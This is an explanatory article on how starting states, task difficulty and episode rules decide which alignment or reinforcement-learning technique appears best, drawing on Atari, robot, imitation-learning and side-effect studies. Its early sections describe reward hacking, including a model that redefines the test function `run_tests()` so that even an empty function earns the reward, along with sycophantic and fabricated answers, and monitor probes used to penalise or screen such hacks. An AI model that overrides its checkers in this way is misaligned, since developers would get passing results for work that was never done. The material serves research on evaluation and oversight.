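# How Starting Conditions, Task Difficulty and Environment Variants Decide Which Alignment Technique Appears to Win

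## What an environment fixes before any technique is trained

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system do what its developers or users intend, or for finding out whether it does. Researchers compare techniques by trying them on models in an environment, which is the set of tasks, rules, tools and rewards that a model is given in training or in a test. The design or choice of environment can decide which technique performs best.

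Whether a technique does better than doing nothing can depend on the starting model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested consistency training, which teaches a model to give answers that agree with one another. The training cut misbehaviour by 9.1 percentage points on average in models prone to cheating on their tasks, but raised it by 4.2 points in models prone to telling users what they want to hear.

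### One environment, taken apart

Most of the vocabulary for such comparisons comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a coding environment simple enough to show all the parts of an environment. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, receives a programming problem from the exercise site LeetCode and writes a solution in Python. It earns 3 points if the solution passes every test and another 0.5 if the code compiles.

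An episode is one attempt, from the prompt to the finished answer. The state is the situation at a given moment in the episode, and a policy is the rule the system uses to pick its next action. For a language model, the policy is the model with its current weights, since the weights determine how probable each answer is for each prompt. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) defines an environment by seven components: the states, the actions, the rule that leads from one state to the next, the reward rule, the probability that an episode begins in each state, a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and the states that end an episode. An alignment technique usually changes one or two of these (a penalty, for instance, changes the reward) and leaves the rest as they are.

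A language model's starting state is its prompt and any files it can open. In the coding environment, this is the problem, some starter code and a note that a function called `run_tests()` will check the answer. The starting-state distribution gives the probability that an episode begins in each possible state. Here it is the distribution of prompts, which cover 992 problems, and Qwen3-4B could solve about 20% of them before training. An agent that works through many steps can also start partway through a task. *MiRL* (2026), which trains command-line agents, starts some episodes from partial transcripts of attempts that went wrong. The starting model, or "starting policy" in older terminology, is the model before the technique is applied.

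For a language model, the reward is often a checker's verdict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this reward as 1 when a verifier accepts answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore depends entirely on the verifier, which the model may be able to override. If the model's answer defines its own `run_tests()`, that function replaces the real checker, and even an empty function is enough to earn the reward.

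That creates two rewards. The proxy reward is the one used in training, in this case a pass from whichever `run_tests()` runs. The true reward is for what the designers wanted, a program that passes the genuine tests. Reward hacking means earning the proxy reward without doing the intended task. Outside the laboratory, the true reward is often too expensive or impossible to measure, which is why people train on proxies. Research environments can measure it because they use tasks with known answers. Countdown-Code, which Wang (2026) describes, lets a model either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the test program, and records separately whether the tests passed and whether the mathematics was right.

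Wong and colleagues train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. They take 16 prompts at each step and sample 16 answers to each. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that three of the sixteen answers are honest and correct, one is a hack, and the other twelve compile but fail. The four passing answers earn 3.5 each and the failures 0.5, so the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation about 1.30. All four passing answers get an advantage of +1.73. GRPO has no way to tell the hack from the honest work.

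Now take a harder problem, on which no honest answer succeeds and the one hack is the only pass. Its advantage rises to +3.87. The algorithm and the loophole are the same as before, and the difficulty of the problem alone has more than doubled the push that a single hack receives. (If all sixteen answers fail alike, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing.)

One common remedy for reward hacking is a monitor, which is a classifier or a second model that flags suspected cases. Developers can use its flags in two alignment techniques: penalty, which lowers the reward of flagged answers, and screening, which drops them from training. One training run of each is not enough to show which technique is better, because every run involves random choices, such as the order in which the problems arrive. The seed is the number that fixes these choices, and Wong and colleagues ran every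 set-up with ten seeds.

### How starting states enter the score

The return of an episode is the total reward it collects, with any discount applied. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$, written $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the return to expect on average when an episode begins in $s$. Averaging those values over the possible starting states, each weighted by its probability $p_0(s)$, gives the policy's overall score:

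$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s} p_0(s)\,V^{\pi}(s)$$

*Contrastive Initial State Buffer for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same expression for the quantity that a robot's training should maximise. The values depend on the policy and its environment, while whoever sets up the episodes chooses the weights.

Suppose there are only two starting states. State 1 might be a short prompt with a clear task, and state 2 a long one with half the instructions missing. A model trained with technique A scores 0.9 from state 1 and 0.4 from state 2. A model trained with technique B scores 0.7 from both. If episodes begin in state 1 with probability $p$, then

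$$J(A) = 0.9p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.5p, \qquad J(B) = 0.7$$

and A wins only when $p$ is above 0.6. A team that samples the two states equally will report 0.65 for A against 0.70 for B. A team whose prompts come from state 1 four times out of five will report 0.80 against 0.70. Both reports are correct. A reader who sees only the averages cannot tell that the two teams tested identical models, which is a good reason to ask for scores by type of starting state.

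The break-even point depends on the size of each technique's lead. A leads by 0.2 in state 1 and trails by 0.3 in state 2, so A comes out ahead overall only if $p$, the weight on state 1, exceeds 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6. Changing the weights can reverse a ranking only if each technique does better than the other from at least one starting state.

The same arithmetic applies when a benchmark averages over whole tasks or environments. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that an algorithm may rank first merely because the weighting of the environments favours it. Leaving a task out gives it a weight of zero. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the scores of more than 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and recomputed the ranking for each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks. Six different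 models came first in at least one selection. Both papers are about machine learning in general and neither tests an alignment technique, but the averaging is the same.

The two-state example holds both policies fixed while the weights change, but in practice the starting states used in training also shape the resulting policy. Anyone comparing techniques therefore chooses two distributions of starting states, one for training and one for testing. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a simulated task of arranging objects on a table. Policies trained with regular resets to the usual starting positions generally did better than policies that had to continue from wherever they had ended up. But when the starting states for testing were drawn uniformly, the policies trained without regular resets were more robust.

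### When a change of environment can reverse a ranking

Statisticians have a standard way to separate what a treatment contributes from what its setting contributes, and it carries over directly. Write the score of technique $T$ in environment $E$ as

$$\text{score}(T,E) = m + t_T + e_E + i_{T,E} + \text{noise}$$

Here $m$ is the average over everything tested. The technique effect $t_T$ is how much better or worse the technique does than that average across all the environments, and the environment effect $e_E$ is how much easier or harder the environment is for all the techniques. The interaction $i_{T,E}$ is the remainder, or how well this technique suits this particular environment. Treating the two starting states above as two environments gives the following breakdown.

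| | Average | Technique effect | Environment effect | Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, state 1 | 0.675 | −0.025 | +0.125 | +0.125 | 0.90 |
| A, state 2 | 0.675 | −0.025 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.40 |
| B, state 1 | 0.675 | +0.025 | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0.70 |
| B, state 2 | 0.675 | +0.025 | −0.125 | +0.125 | 0.70 |

To rank A against B in one environment, subtract:

$$\text{score}(A,E) - \text{score}(B,E) = (t_A - t_B) + (i_{A,E} - i_{B,E}) + \text{noise}$$

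The environment effect cancels out of the gap because it changes both scores by the same amount. The difference between the technique effects remains, but it is the same in every environment, so only the interaction and the noise can make the gap positive in one environment and negative in another. In the table, the technique effects favour B by 0.05 throughout, while the interaction favours A by 0.25 in state 1 and B by 0.25 in state 2. A therefore wins by 0.20 in state 1 and loses by 0.30 in state 2. If the interaction had been only 0.03 in either direction, B would have won both.

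A genuine reversal therefore requires an interaction, but an interaction is often not a reversal. It can even be an artefact of the units. Suppose a remedy cuts hacking from 40% to 20% in one environment and from 10% to 5% in another. Its effect is 20 percentage points in the first and 5 in the second, but in both it halves the rate and beats doing nothing. A change in ranking is stronger evidence, because no rescaling of the final scores can produce one as long as higher scores stay higher.

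The environment's effect cancels only if both techniques ran in the same environment. If A's published score comes from one environment and B's from another, the gap between the scores includes the difference between the two environment effects, which a reader may well mistake for a difference between the techniques. This is probably the easiest mistake to make when comparing results across papers.

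When two environments seem to disagree about a pair of techniques, then, there are three things that may have happened.

The ranking may truly have reversed. If so, the interaction is larger than the difference in technique effects, and repeating the runs with fresh seeds reproduces both of the opposite verdicts. A detail that looks trivial can cause such a reversal. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compared two variants of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward, and found that an evaluation of learning algorithms on one variant did not replicate on the other. Environment variants share a nominal task but differ in a detail, so a paper that reports results "on Hopper" also needs to specify the variant. This evidence, too, comes from machine learning in general.

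The reversal may also be noise. If four of ten runs hack under one technique and six of ten under another, the gap is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 22, so ten new seeds for each could easily reverse the ranking. Actual alignment results can be at least this noisy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* reports that one way of generating the training labels lowered reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6, and that hacking rose in roughly a fifth of the runs. Someone who did only one run would have had about a one-in-five chance of concluding that the method increases hacking.

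The comparison of penalty with screening is harder to interpret. Besides the coding environment, Wong and colleagues built a medical chat in which the model can cheat by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and a biography task in which it can cheat by inventing facts. They detected cheating with a probe, a monitor that reads the model's internal activations. Screening reduced hacking more than a penalty did in the medical chat, but slightly less in the biography task. This reversal may be a real interaction between technique and environment, or it may vanish with more seeds. The margin in the biography task was small, and the probe there caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training, which gave both techniques little signal.

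The remaining possibility is that a change of set-up alters the scores without changing how the techniques rank. In the coding environment, easier problems reduced hacking both with and without a monitor, which is mostly an environment effect. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) likewise found that a broader spread of starting states tends to make learning harder for simulated walking robots. Such findings are useful to anyone who wants less hacking or a better robot, but they offer little help in choosing a technique. A large swing in scores after a change of set-up is not enough to show that the set-up affects the ranking.

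### The choices a comparer makes

Several of the choices below come as defaults in somebody else's code, and a comparer can make them without noticing.

1. How episodes begin and end: which prompts, files or partial transcripts the system starts from, how often each occurs, and what stops the episode.
2. The point of comparison for techniques that penalise an agent for changing its surroundings. Such a technique needs some state to measure the change from, and often that is the starting state itself.
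3. How difficult the training tasks are. The usual measure is the solve rate, the share of tasks that the model solves honestly, taken before training begins.
4. How far the system outstrips the person or model that oversees it.
5. The starting model, including any bad habits that it brings along. The split verdict on consistency training turned on this choice.
6. Which kind of reward hacking the environment makes possible. Overwriting a test, flattering a patient and making up a date of birth are different behaviours, and a remedy for one may do little about another.
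7. The test tasks and the way of scoring them. Developers need some tests to tune a technique against, and others that they leave alone until the end; an environment kept back in this way is a held-out environment. In a comparison on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic gives its benchmarks separate roles along these lines, with a further group to check that a model's general capabilities survive.
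8. How many seeds to run, and how large and how repeatable a gap has to be before anyone names a winner.

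## Choosing how episodes begin and end

The simplest choice is to start every episode in the same state, which makes results easy to reproduce but lets a system do well by memorizing one situation. Researchers can vary the start by letting a random amount of time pass first, by starting partway through a human's attempt, or by drawing from a wide range of states. They can end the episode as soon as the system succeeds or fails, which saves computing time, or let it run for a fixed number of steps.

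Most experiments on how episodes begin and end compare general learning algorithms on video games and simulated robots. The experiments on alignment techniques test methods that learn what people want from demonstrations or preferences. The rule for ending an episode can reveal part of what these methods are supposed to learn.

### Atari games: where to start

The Arcade Learning Environment is a widely used test platform that runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. In its original form, each game always starts in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome. An algorithm can therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of actions and ignoring the screen.

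One remedy is to begin with "no-ops", where the agent does nothing for a random number of moves, often up to 30, before it takes control. This is easy to do and doesn't interfere with the agent's choices once it starts playing, but the resulting starts all lie close together, and the delay makes no difference in the game Freeway. Another remedy is "human starts", which place the agent at points taken from a person's game. These test the agent in situations it may never have reached by itself. But somebody has to choose the points, and scores from different points are hard to compare, since a player who joins a game of Pong late can no longer score the full 21 points.

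*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) compared two algorithms on 49 games, using both kinds of start. DQN (deep Q-network) was the first algorithm to reach human level on a large share of Atari games. Gorila is a version of DQN that trains on many machines, with 100 copies playing in parallel. Gorila won 31 games with no-op starts and 41 with human starts. The paper's score tables show that the winner changed on ten games, each time from DQN to Gorila. On Crazy Climber, for example, DQN scored 114,103 points to Gorila's 85,919 with no-op starts, but 50,992 to Gorila's 65,451 with human starts.

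Gorila therefore came out ahead overall on both tests, but the winner on about a fifth of the individual games depended on the test. Nair and colleagues suggest that Gorila performs better from unfamiliar states because its parallel copies encounter more of them in training. That is plausible, but the no-op episodes had a five-minute limit and the human-start episodes a thirty-minute limit, so some of the ten changes may be due to the different time limits. A few of the margins were also very small. On Pong, for example, DQN went from leading by 0.6 points to trailing by 0.5.

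When more than two algorithms are compared, the middle of the ranking can change while the top and bottom stay the same. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six extensions of DQN into one agent, also called Rainbow, and listed its scores beside those of DQN and several single extensions. The scores below are medians over 57 games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human expert.

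| Agent | No-op starts | Place | Human starts | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 223% | 1 | 153% | 1 |
| Distributional DQN | 164% | 2 | 125% | 3 |
| Dueling double DQN | 151% | 3 | 117% | 4 |
| Prioritized double DQN | 140% | 4 | 128% | 2 |
| Noisy DQN | 118% | 5 | 102% | 6 |
| Double DQN | 117% | 6 | 110% | 5 |
| DQN | 79% | 7 | 68% | 7 |

Every agent scored lower from human starts. Prioritized double DQN lost the least among the agents near the top and rose from fourth place to second. Rainbow was the best agent under either test, but the choice of which single extension to build on would depend on the test. The middle of this table is weak evidence because Hessel and colleagues ran some of the agents themselves and took the scores of others from earlier papers.

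### Atari games: sticky actions

An algorithm can still memorise what follows the starting state when that state is changed. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with an algorithm called the Brute, which stores every sequence of moves it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for something better. In an earlier comparison on the original platform, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. According to Machado and colleagues, methods like the Brute still do well with no-ops or human starts because the game remains perfectly predictable after the first state.

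Their own remedy, sticky actions, adds chance throughout the episode. At each time step the environment repeats the previous action with probability $\varsigma$ and carries out the agent's new choice otherwise:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* sets $\varsigma$, the probability that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking its new one, to 0.25. If an agent keeps pressing a new button, the chance that the game still hasn't responded after three time steps is less than 2%, so a policy that reacts to the screen loses little. A memorised sequence soon drifts out of step with the game. The agent can also choose a different action during the delay, which matters in games such as Q*bert, where one wrong move costs a life. Replacing some of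 the agent's actions with random ones would also defeat memorisation, but it could make a careful player step off the edge.

Machado and colleagues ran the Brute, DQN and Sarsa(λ), an older algorithm that used hand-designed features, on five games. Each cell gives the average score without sticky actions, then the average score with them.

| Game | Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
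| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

On Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute fell from first place to last. The gaps are many times larger than the spread between runs, so these reversals are real. Sarsa(λ) and DQN also changed places on Space Invaders, but less clearly, because Sarsa's original lead of 50 points was smaller than the standard deviation of its own runs (86).

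The rankings reverse only when one of the algorithms being compared memorises. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for such experiments, compared DQN with Rainbow and found that sticky actions usually lowered both scores but left Rainbow ahead. When both algorithms react to what they see, sticky actions seem mainly to make the environment harder for both. However, researchers may not know in advance which algorithms are memorising.

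Researchers also choose when an Atari episode ends. In games with several lives, some end a training episode when the agent loses a life and others wait until the game is over. Ending at the loss of a life may teach an agent to avoid dying, but Machado and colleagues cite evidence that it can hurt performance. They recommend waiting until the game is over because this needs no special knowledge of the game. They also warn against giving each algorithm the same number of training episodes. In many games a better player survives longer, so an algorithm that learns quickly gets longer episodes and therefore more training data, which can widen its lead. Giving each algorithm the same number of frames avoids this problem.

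### Wide starting states for robots

Standard tasks for simulated walking robots usually start the robot upright, or nearly so, and end the episode when it falls. This speeds up training because the robot does not spend most of its time lying on the floor. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* that the resulting policies were brittle. A simulated walker that moved well from the usual start fell over after a small push and could not get up.

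They then built harder versions of the tasks. The walker sometimes started flat on the ground, falling did not end the episode, the reward favoured getting up, and the robots were heavier or weaker. On the walker, they compared a linear policy, an "RBF" policy that adds random wave-like features to the linear form, and a neural network. In the standard task, the linear policy scored 4,881, the RBF policy 5,631 and the network 5,594. In the harder version, the largest RBF policy again came first, followed by the network and then the linear policy.

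The order stayed the same, but this is weak evidence that widening the range of starting states doesn't change rankings. The original gap between first and second was under 1%, each learning curve averaged only three runs, and the reward, stopping rule and physics changed along with the starting states.

The effect on robustness is clearer. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained some policies with early termination, some without termination but from narrow starts, and some from diverse starts. They tested all the robots from the same starting position and disturbed them, for example by pushing the walker and the hopper for half a second. No policy had been trained with such pushes. Diverse starts were important for the best results. The broad starts that slowed learning in *Learning to Locomote* also produced policies that were more robust when the test starts differed from the usual ones.

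If one technique trains from a narrow range of starting conditions and another from a wide range, a short test from only the usual start may favour the first, while a longer test with disturbances may favour the second. The training starts are then part of the technique, so anyone comparing the two should either equalise the starts or report that they differ.

A sound way to study how starting conditions affect training is to vary them while keeping the test the same. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) did this with agents that had to learn in one long life, without resets. In a hunting task, the training world began with both wary deer and tame deer that walked towards the agent. Once the agent had caught the tame deer, only the wary ones remained. The test used only the original task, and agents trained with such help did better on it than agents trained with extra rewards for intermediate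 steps. The study used the same learning algorithm throughout, so it compares ways of training and does not show whether a helpful start would change the ranking of algorithms.

### The Hopper study

*Can we hop in general?* comes closer to isolating the stopping rule by comparing variants of Hopper, the one-legged robot from the previous section. Two widely used software suites each have their own version. In the OpenAI Gym version, the robot earns a bonus for staying upright and another for moving forward, and the episode ends if it topples. In the DeepMind Control version, the body has an extra link and joint, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The episode always lasts 1,000 steps, so a robot that falls early can spend the remaining steps on the ground earning nothing.

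The study tested four algorithms. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns directly from trial and error. MBPO and ALM are model-based, so they also learn to predict how the environment will respond. The fourth, DIAYN, learns a set of distinct behaviours without any reward from the task. Each algorithm kept the same settings in every variant. For the three that use the task's reward, the study ran 30 seeds and drew 95% confidence intervals around the average scores.

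On the Gym version, both model-based algorithms matched or beat SAC. On the DeepMind version they earned no reward, while SAC struggled but learned something. The version tested would therefore determine whether a reader chose a model-based algorithm or SAC. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, given 30 seeds and the model-based algorithms' scores of zero on the DeepMind version.

Early termination was the most obvious explanation, so the study added a third variant, the Gym Hopper with termination switched off. SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, but MBPO did poorly. Termination therefore matters for MBPO, and its absence is probably why MBPO falls behind SAC. The lack of termination cannot explain why ALM fails on the DeepMind version, since ALM did well without it on the Gym robot. The remaining possible explanations are the robot's body and the reward, which the study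 did not separate.

The comparison may also favor the Gym version, because all four algorithms were first published with results on it, and their settings came from that work or from standard code. Moderate retuning did not fix MBPO or ALM, but a more thorough search might have. The finding applies to these particular algorithms with these settings, not to model-based learning in general, since another model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind version.

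DIAYN has no task score, so the study evaluated it by eye. The algorithm rewards the agent when a classifier can identify which of its behaviours it is performing. The original DIAYN paper reported a variety of dynamic movements on a Gym version with early termination. On the DeepMind version, nearly all the behaviours that the study displayed were poses, in which the robot moved into a distinctive position within 50 to 100 steps and stayed there. The robot can earn the reward by lying still in a recognisable shape, and nothing prevents this without early termination. The dynamic movements in the original results therefore came partly from the termination rule, not from DIAYN alone.

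### How the end of an episode can give away the goal

So far the environment has supplied the reward. Many alignment techniques must infer it from people, because nobody can write down exactly what the system should do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, and imitation learning copies the demonstrator's behaviour. Ending an episode early matters more for these techniques, because it can give the learner information that should have come from the human.

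Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced the problem in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell an expert's steps from the learner's. For each state $s$ and action $a$ it outputs $D(s,a)$, the estimated probability that the step came from the expert. The learner earns a reward for looking like the expert, and one common formula for that reward is

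$$r(s,a) = -\log(1 - D(s,a))$$

This reward is never negative. The usual code assigns zero value to everything after an episode ends, so ending the episode gives up further positive rewards, whatever the expert was trying to do.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A learner could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal.

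Consider what a perfect discriminator would make of the looping learner. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so $D = 1/2$ and the reward is 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the learner's, so $D = 2/3$ and the reward is 1.10. The expert never goes backwards, so that step earns 0. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99 per step, the two returns are

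$$R_{\text{expert}} = 0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78$$

$$R_{\text{loop}} = 0.69 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.69 + 0.99^3 \times 1.10 \approx 2.44$$

The detour yields about 37% more reward than copying the expert exactly. The direct route would yield more only if the reward for the step from 1 to 2 were below about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, and here it is 63%.

A better discriminator would not help. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an ideal one, which gives a fixed reward of $R$ whenever the learner does what the expert would do and zero otherwise. In the three-state task, the loop would still earn more than the direct route, 2.95$R$ compared with 1.99$R$.

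Another common formula, $r(s,a) = \log D(s,a)$, is never positive. It has the opposite bias, because each extra step can only lower the total reward, so the learner does best to end the episode quickly. This helps when the aim is to finish fast but ruins tasks where the aim is to stay upright. A third method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses a reward that can be positive or negative. Early in training, though, the discriminator can easily tell the learner's clumsy behaviour from the expert's and gives mostly negative rewards, so the learner may again do best to end the episode quickly.

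The way episodes end can explain much of a technique's apparent success. Kostrikov and colleagues kept GAIL's positive reward but replaced its discriminator with one that had seen no demonstrations and always output 0.5. On Hopper, where staying upright keeps the episode going, the agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly on the expert's actions. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, the same reward formula failed completely, even with a trained discriminator and 600 human demonstrations.

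Their remedy is to treat the end of the episode as a state with a learned reward of its own, $r(s_{\text{end}})$. The return from the last step $T$ becomes

$$R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r(s_{\text{end}})}{1-\gamma}$$

instead of $r(s_T,a_T)$ alone. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the end state's reward counts 99 times over, so if the experts usually reach the goal, stopping there becomes well worth it. With this change, the learner quickly picked up the arm tasks from human demonstrations.

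### Reversals among techniques that learn from people

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) tested the bias directly with two versions of a tiny environment in which the agent can either move back and forth for ten steps or end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in the first version and −1 in the second, so the best policy is to continue in the first and stop in the second. They ran three published implementations of GAIL with 15 seeds each. Two matched the expert in the first version and did worse than random in the second, while the third did the reverse.

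This ranking reversal among alignment techniques is particularly awkward because all three programs have the same name. Anyone who had tested only the first version would have concluded that the third implementation was broken. Freire and colleagues used toy environments and left most settings at their defaults, but the mechanism is the same one Kostrikov and colleagues found in simulated robots.

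The starting state can similarly overturn the expected ranking. In another of their environments, the agent chooses left or right twice and ends at one of four leaves. The expert starts at the root and always goes right, to the best leaf. The learner starts one step down the left branch and has to choose between a leaf worth +1 and one worth −1. The expert never visits that branch, so its demonstrations contain nothing about this choice. All the techniques that relied on demonstrations failed. Those that learned a reward for particular actions did worse than random, because they had learned that going right is good and here the better leaf was on the left. A technique that learns from preferences between pairs of attempts succeeded, because it could compare attempts from the learner's starting point.

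Preference learning had no general advantage. In an environment where only one sequence of ten two-way choices earns a reward, it did worse than the techniques that learned from demonstrations, because it had to find that sequence by chance while they could copy it. Whether demonstrations or preferences appear to work better therefore depends on whether the demonstrations cover the learner's starting states and on how hard good behaviour is to find by chance. The preferences in these experiments came from the true reward and not from people, so preference learning might do worse with real preference data.

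### When to fix the length

The documentation for imitation, a software library for these techniques, points out that even after the bias is removed from a technique, the stopping rule contains information about the goal. Longer episodes are better in CartPole, where an episode ends when a pole falls over, while shorter ones are better in MountainCar, where it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. A technique can therefore succeed on either of these popular tasks by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. A correction like that of Kostrikov and colleagues lets all techniques use this information equally, but success is still weak evidence of how well they would learn a goal from people.

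The library's developers therefore recommend testing such techniques only in episodes of fixed length. By default, the software blocks training with GAIL, AIRL or its preference-learning method on variable-length episodes. It doesn't check episode length for behavioural cloning, which learns from single steps and cannot exploit the leak. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a companion project that supplies versions of standard robot tasks without informative episode endings. The project also removes other giveaways, such as a game score visible on the screen.

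Fixing episode length gives up the benefits of early termination, which speeds up training by cutting out stretches where the agent's actions no longer matter. The Hopper study also showed that an algorithm tuned with early termination can perform worse without it. When the environment supplies the reward, early termination may be a reasonable part of the task, provided that every technique gets the same rule. For a technique that has to learn the reward, fixed length is the better default. According to the imitation documentation, researchers may make an exception when the stopping rule is trivial and the behaviour complex, such as when a robot hand must solve a Rubik's cube and the episode stops if the robot falls, but they should disclose it prominently.

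The same choices arise for language-model agents, although results from games and simulated robots cannot show how large the effects would be. Instead of a human start, an agent may continue a transcript that somebody else began, and its episode may end early because it reaches a step limit or decides to submit. By the same arithmetic as in the three-state task, a learned judge that gives every step a positive score could reward an agent for dragging out its work, and one that only deducts points could reward it for giving up. Researchers who compare techniques using such a judge can check for this by running each technique on tasks that call for persistence and tasks that call for stopping early, and reporting the two scores separately.

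## Techniques that measure change from the starting state

Some alignment techniques are defined in terms of the starting state, so changing that state changes what the technique rewards as well as how hard the test is. Impact penalties often reduce an agent's reward for departing from the starting state. Preference inference uses the state in which an agent finds the world as evidence of what people want.

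### Penalties and their baselines

A designer who asks a robot to carry a box across a room may forget to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. Researchers call such unwanted changes side effects, and nobody can list them all in advance. An impact penalty discourages change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

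$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and the weight $\beta$ sets the price of deviation. With a suitable weight, saving a second isn't worth a broken vase, but an agent that has to make an omelette will still break eggs.

There are three common baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the episode began.
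- The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state it would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the last step, and then done nothing for that one step.

Each baseline assumes something different about what keeps the world in good order. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes these assumptions: the world was already well arranged at the start, its own processes were going to arrange it well, or those processes, including other people, keep rearranging it well in response to the agent.

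### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues built small grid environments in which a bad choice of baseline makes the agent behave badly. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast with or without knocking the dish off the belt. The starting-state baseline counts eaten sushi as a deviation even though the agent did not cause it, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. This behaviour is called interference.

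In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The inaction baseline fails here because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent is penalized at every step. If the penalty is $c$ per step and 15 steps remain, leaving the vase off the belt earns $50 - 15c$, while putting it back after one step earns roughly $50 - c$. The second is better for any positive $c$, so lowering the penalty's weight doesn't help. The agent collects its reward and then lets the vase break, which is called offsetting.

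The stepwise baseline avoids both problems because it penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it. But it can fail to penalize delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would follow from the actual state and from the baseline state if the agent did nothing more, and compare the two outcomes.

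The third environment, Box, tests the deviation measure. The agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent can move it again. Neither route lets the agent return to the exact starting state.

Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in the discounted version it shrinks by a factor of 0.99 for each step of the journey. The simplest measure, unreachability, asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline:

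$$d_{UR} = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

This reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state $x$ in the set of states $S$:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x),\, 0\big)$$

A box in the corner puts more states out of reach, so it costs more. Attainable utility replaces the states with $K$ auxiliary reward functions, where $V_k(s)$ is the best return that the agent could get from state $s$ if it pursued reward $k$:

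$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|V_k(s'_t) - V_k(s_t)\big|$$

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the technique in *Conservative Agency*, uses this measure. The auxiliary rewards can be random, and five of them were enough to protect the box in Turner's version of that environment, probably because damage that spoils one goal tends to spoil many others.

The table gives the 2018 verdicts for the discounted versions.

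| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | passes | passes | fails |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | fails | passes | passes |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | fails | passes | passes |
| Inaction | Unreachability | passes | fails | fails |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | passes | fails | passes |
| Inaction | Attainable utility | passes | fails or mixed | passes |
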